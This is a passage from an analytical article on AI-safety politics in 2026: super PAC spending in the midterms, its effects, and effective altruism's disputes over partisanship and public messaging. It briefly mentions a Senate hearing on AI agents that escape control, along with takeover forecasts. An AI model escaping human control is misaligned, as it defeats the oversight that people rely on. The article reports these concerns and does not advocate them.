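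### Money in the midterms

Other campaigners tried to influence who sat in Congress. Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, has one super PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run the Public First network. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, also works with both parties. Moffatt runs it with Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer.

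NDTV Profit published these results shortly after the November elections:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Best-known backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
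| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled |

Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's AI law, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. On these figures, Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, though some accounts blame technology money for his loss. One set of advertisements, which a co-founder of Palantir helped to pay for, accused him of profiting from the company's work for the immigration authorities. Bores had worked at Palantir and said he quit over that work. The accusation was a much better line of attack in a Manhattan Democratic primary than his support for AI safety.

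The victory provoked a backlash against the winners. OpenAI employees were so angry that Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. A new group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June to oppose Leading the Future. Public First's organisers attributed their own fundraising to the backlash.

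Bores's campaign also exposed a disagreement among his supporters. At its Manhattan town hall in March, Humans First asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic. Public First was using Anthropic's money to help Bores. Because a super PAC spends independently of the candidate, he could technically have kept the pledge, but voters who distrust AI money might have seen little difference between that and taking the money himself.

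### Why the success rates can't be compared

The two groups had different aims, so Leading the Future's 85 percent and Public First's 59 percent are not directly comparable. Leading the Future spent money on many candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. Public First backed fewer candidates and spent more on each, about $3.7 million compared with $1.1 million, assuming all of each group's spending went to these races.

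Suppose each of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, and each of Public First's 17 had an even chance. About 46 of Leading the Future's candidates and eight or nine of Public First's would then be expected to win. On those assumptions, Leading the Future's candidates did slightly worse than expected and Public First's did slightly better. That wouldn't show that Public First's money worked, because 17 candidates with even chances would produce ten or more winners about three times in ten. Nobody has published the candidates' real odds, so the example only shows how much win rates depend on which candidates a group supports.

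The election was also a Democratic wave. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both groups campaigned mostly in the primaries and largely stayed out of general elections. A candidate they helped in March might therefore have won in November for reasons unrelated to AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, ran in San Francisco, which would have elected a Democrat anyway. Public First can claim more credit for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary after one of its super PACs spent more than $1.6 million to support her.

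Some candidates also lost in the wave despite very large spending on their behalf. A super PAC close to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who wanted more protection for children online. Carson concluded that supporting data centres can't help a candidate, and Guardrails Alliance called siding with the industry a catastrophe. Both raise money by making such claims, and Democrats were winning nearly everywhere that night, so Graham might have lost whatever her view on AI.

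The evidence that voters disliked AI is stronger than the evidence that it decided their votes. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. But in polls before the election, few people ranked AI among their main concerns.

Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI. Public First chose people with clearer records, such as Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican with a bill on testing AI for nuclear risks. They will probably be more dependable allies.

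However, Leading the Future needs much less from its allies than Public First does. It mainly wants to prevent or weaken legislation, and its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Public First has to help find those votes, get a bill through the House and then persuade a president who calls the danger a hoax.

### Whether to side with the Democrats

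The Democrats' victory strengthened some rationalists' existing argument that trying to stay neutral is futile. They expected AI to threaten the jobs of educated professionals, who mostly vote Democratic, while employers gained. They argued that the left would therefore want to restrict AI whatever effective altruists did, and that campaigners who joined early could shape its demands. One of them correctly predicted that opponents would bring up old comments about shrimp welfare. Casar wants AI to be a top priority for the Democratic majority in the House, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas.

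Leicht argues for funding both parties. Staff at the leading labs will soon be rich from share sales, and many will want to spend their money on AI policy. He warns that giving it all to a few visible groups will provoke a backlash, and he has already seen candidates avoid the subject because of the industry's spending. He wants to help presidential hopefuls in both parties talk sensibly about safety before 2028, so that the primaries don't push them into opposing positions.

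A related dispute is about what the movement should ask for. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, McCoy says that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever has organised voters. He would recruit people through their worries about jobs, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, calls such issues side roads to the destination. Leicht fears that a movement about everything may settle for a law on data centres and forget about loss of control.

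Sherman's career shows another danger of popular campaigning. The Center for AI Safety hired him to engage the public but parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that decades of climate activism produced little violence against oil executives and that organising gives angry people something better to do. That is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because climate campaigners rarely say that everyone will be dead by 2030.

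Leicht has the better case on the narrower question of parties. Trump will be president until January 2029, so a bill that only Democrats support has almost no chance of becoming law before then. Democrats' own voters are pushing them to act, so they don't need the AI safety movement's endorsement. They may need its expertise, but campaigners can offer that without joining the party, and the few Republicans who care about the issue would be much harder to replace. The movement's neutrality has to be real, though. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump, accused effective altruists of hiring Republican lobbyists for cover while their staff and donors remained overwhelmingly Democratic, an accusation that is hard to rebut after Humans First.

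### What officials know and voters don't

Effective altruists have a bad reputation in Washington for two opposite reasons. A former Biden official, quoted in Transformer, said Silicon Valley sees them as one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren, the left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, said everyone else mostly asks who they are.

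The effective altruism label does the most harm where a few people can block a proposal. Trump's advisers knew about effective altruism, disliked it, and could use it to dismiss a proposal without discussing its merits. Legislators seem to have cared less. After Coxon's resignation, thezvi reports, Nate Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came through the room with urgent questions. Casar had already taken up the issue after reading the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky.

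A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing that autumn on AI agents that escape control. The witnesses included the president of METR, the testing organisation that the *New York Post* had mocked over pronouns, and Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts of an AI takeover. According to an observer whom thezvi quotes, senators from both parties wanted new laws and stricter liability for developers, and one asked whether AI self-improvement should be illegal. The observer is an enthusiast describing a single hearing, but the senators did invite people from the network that the White House was denouncing, and asked them about the hack of Hugging Face.

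Voters rarely hear the argument about effective altruism. Yáñez-Richards notes that executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are trying to win voters over by talking about AI's benefits. Candidates who ran against the industry talked about electricity bills, children and billionaires. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat who easily held his Senate seat in Georgia, did mention extinction in his victory speech, but he was criticizing the technology executives who build bunkers while warning of it.

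### Effective altruism explains itself

For most of its history the movement put little effort into persuading the public. Many AI safety researchers thought publicity might start a race to build superintelligence, and Transformer suggests they were right to worry, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the subject helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Closed meetings also made them look secretive. In a survey from around 2024, 17 prominent people in the field named insularity as one of its worst mistakes. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders would find it hard to trust people whose stated motives kept leading to the same results as seeking power.

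The attacks of September 2026 changed the movement's approach. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that some of the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to misunderstand in good faith, and that it could explain them better. He wanted to open up rather than retreat, because people were curious. Singer also defended the movement, writing that he had first taken the Pentagon's slogan against it for satire and pointing to the money it has raised for the poor.

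This is a sensible way to answer the charge that effective altruists are a cult, but it mostly defends the part of the movement that Trump's allies mind least. Evidence that malaria nets save lives doesn't explain to a sceptical Republican why an AI model might escape control. Robinson also rightly stressed that effective altruism is about more than AI, but the administration is attacking it because of AI. Publishing a list of the groups the movement's donors have started or funded would be more useful, since critics will keep looking for them.

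No pollster has yet reported whether the new openness has changed anyone's opinion. *The Economist*, in Hindustan Times, took the administration's hostility as a sign of the movement's influence. At the New York conference, Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP that the movement's work on AI safety had been "quite valuable". Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, described it as a movement based on shared values, not identity. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, said it was good that the movement has no leader, even if that means "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Without a leader, nobody had the authority to confirm or deny Sacks's claim that Humans First was an effective altruist front.
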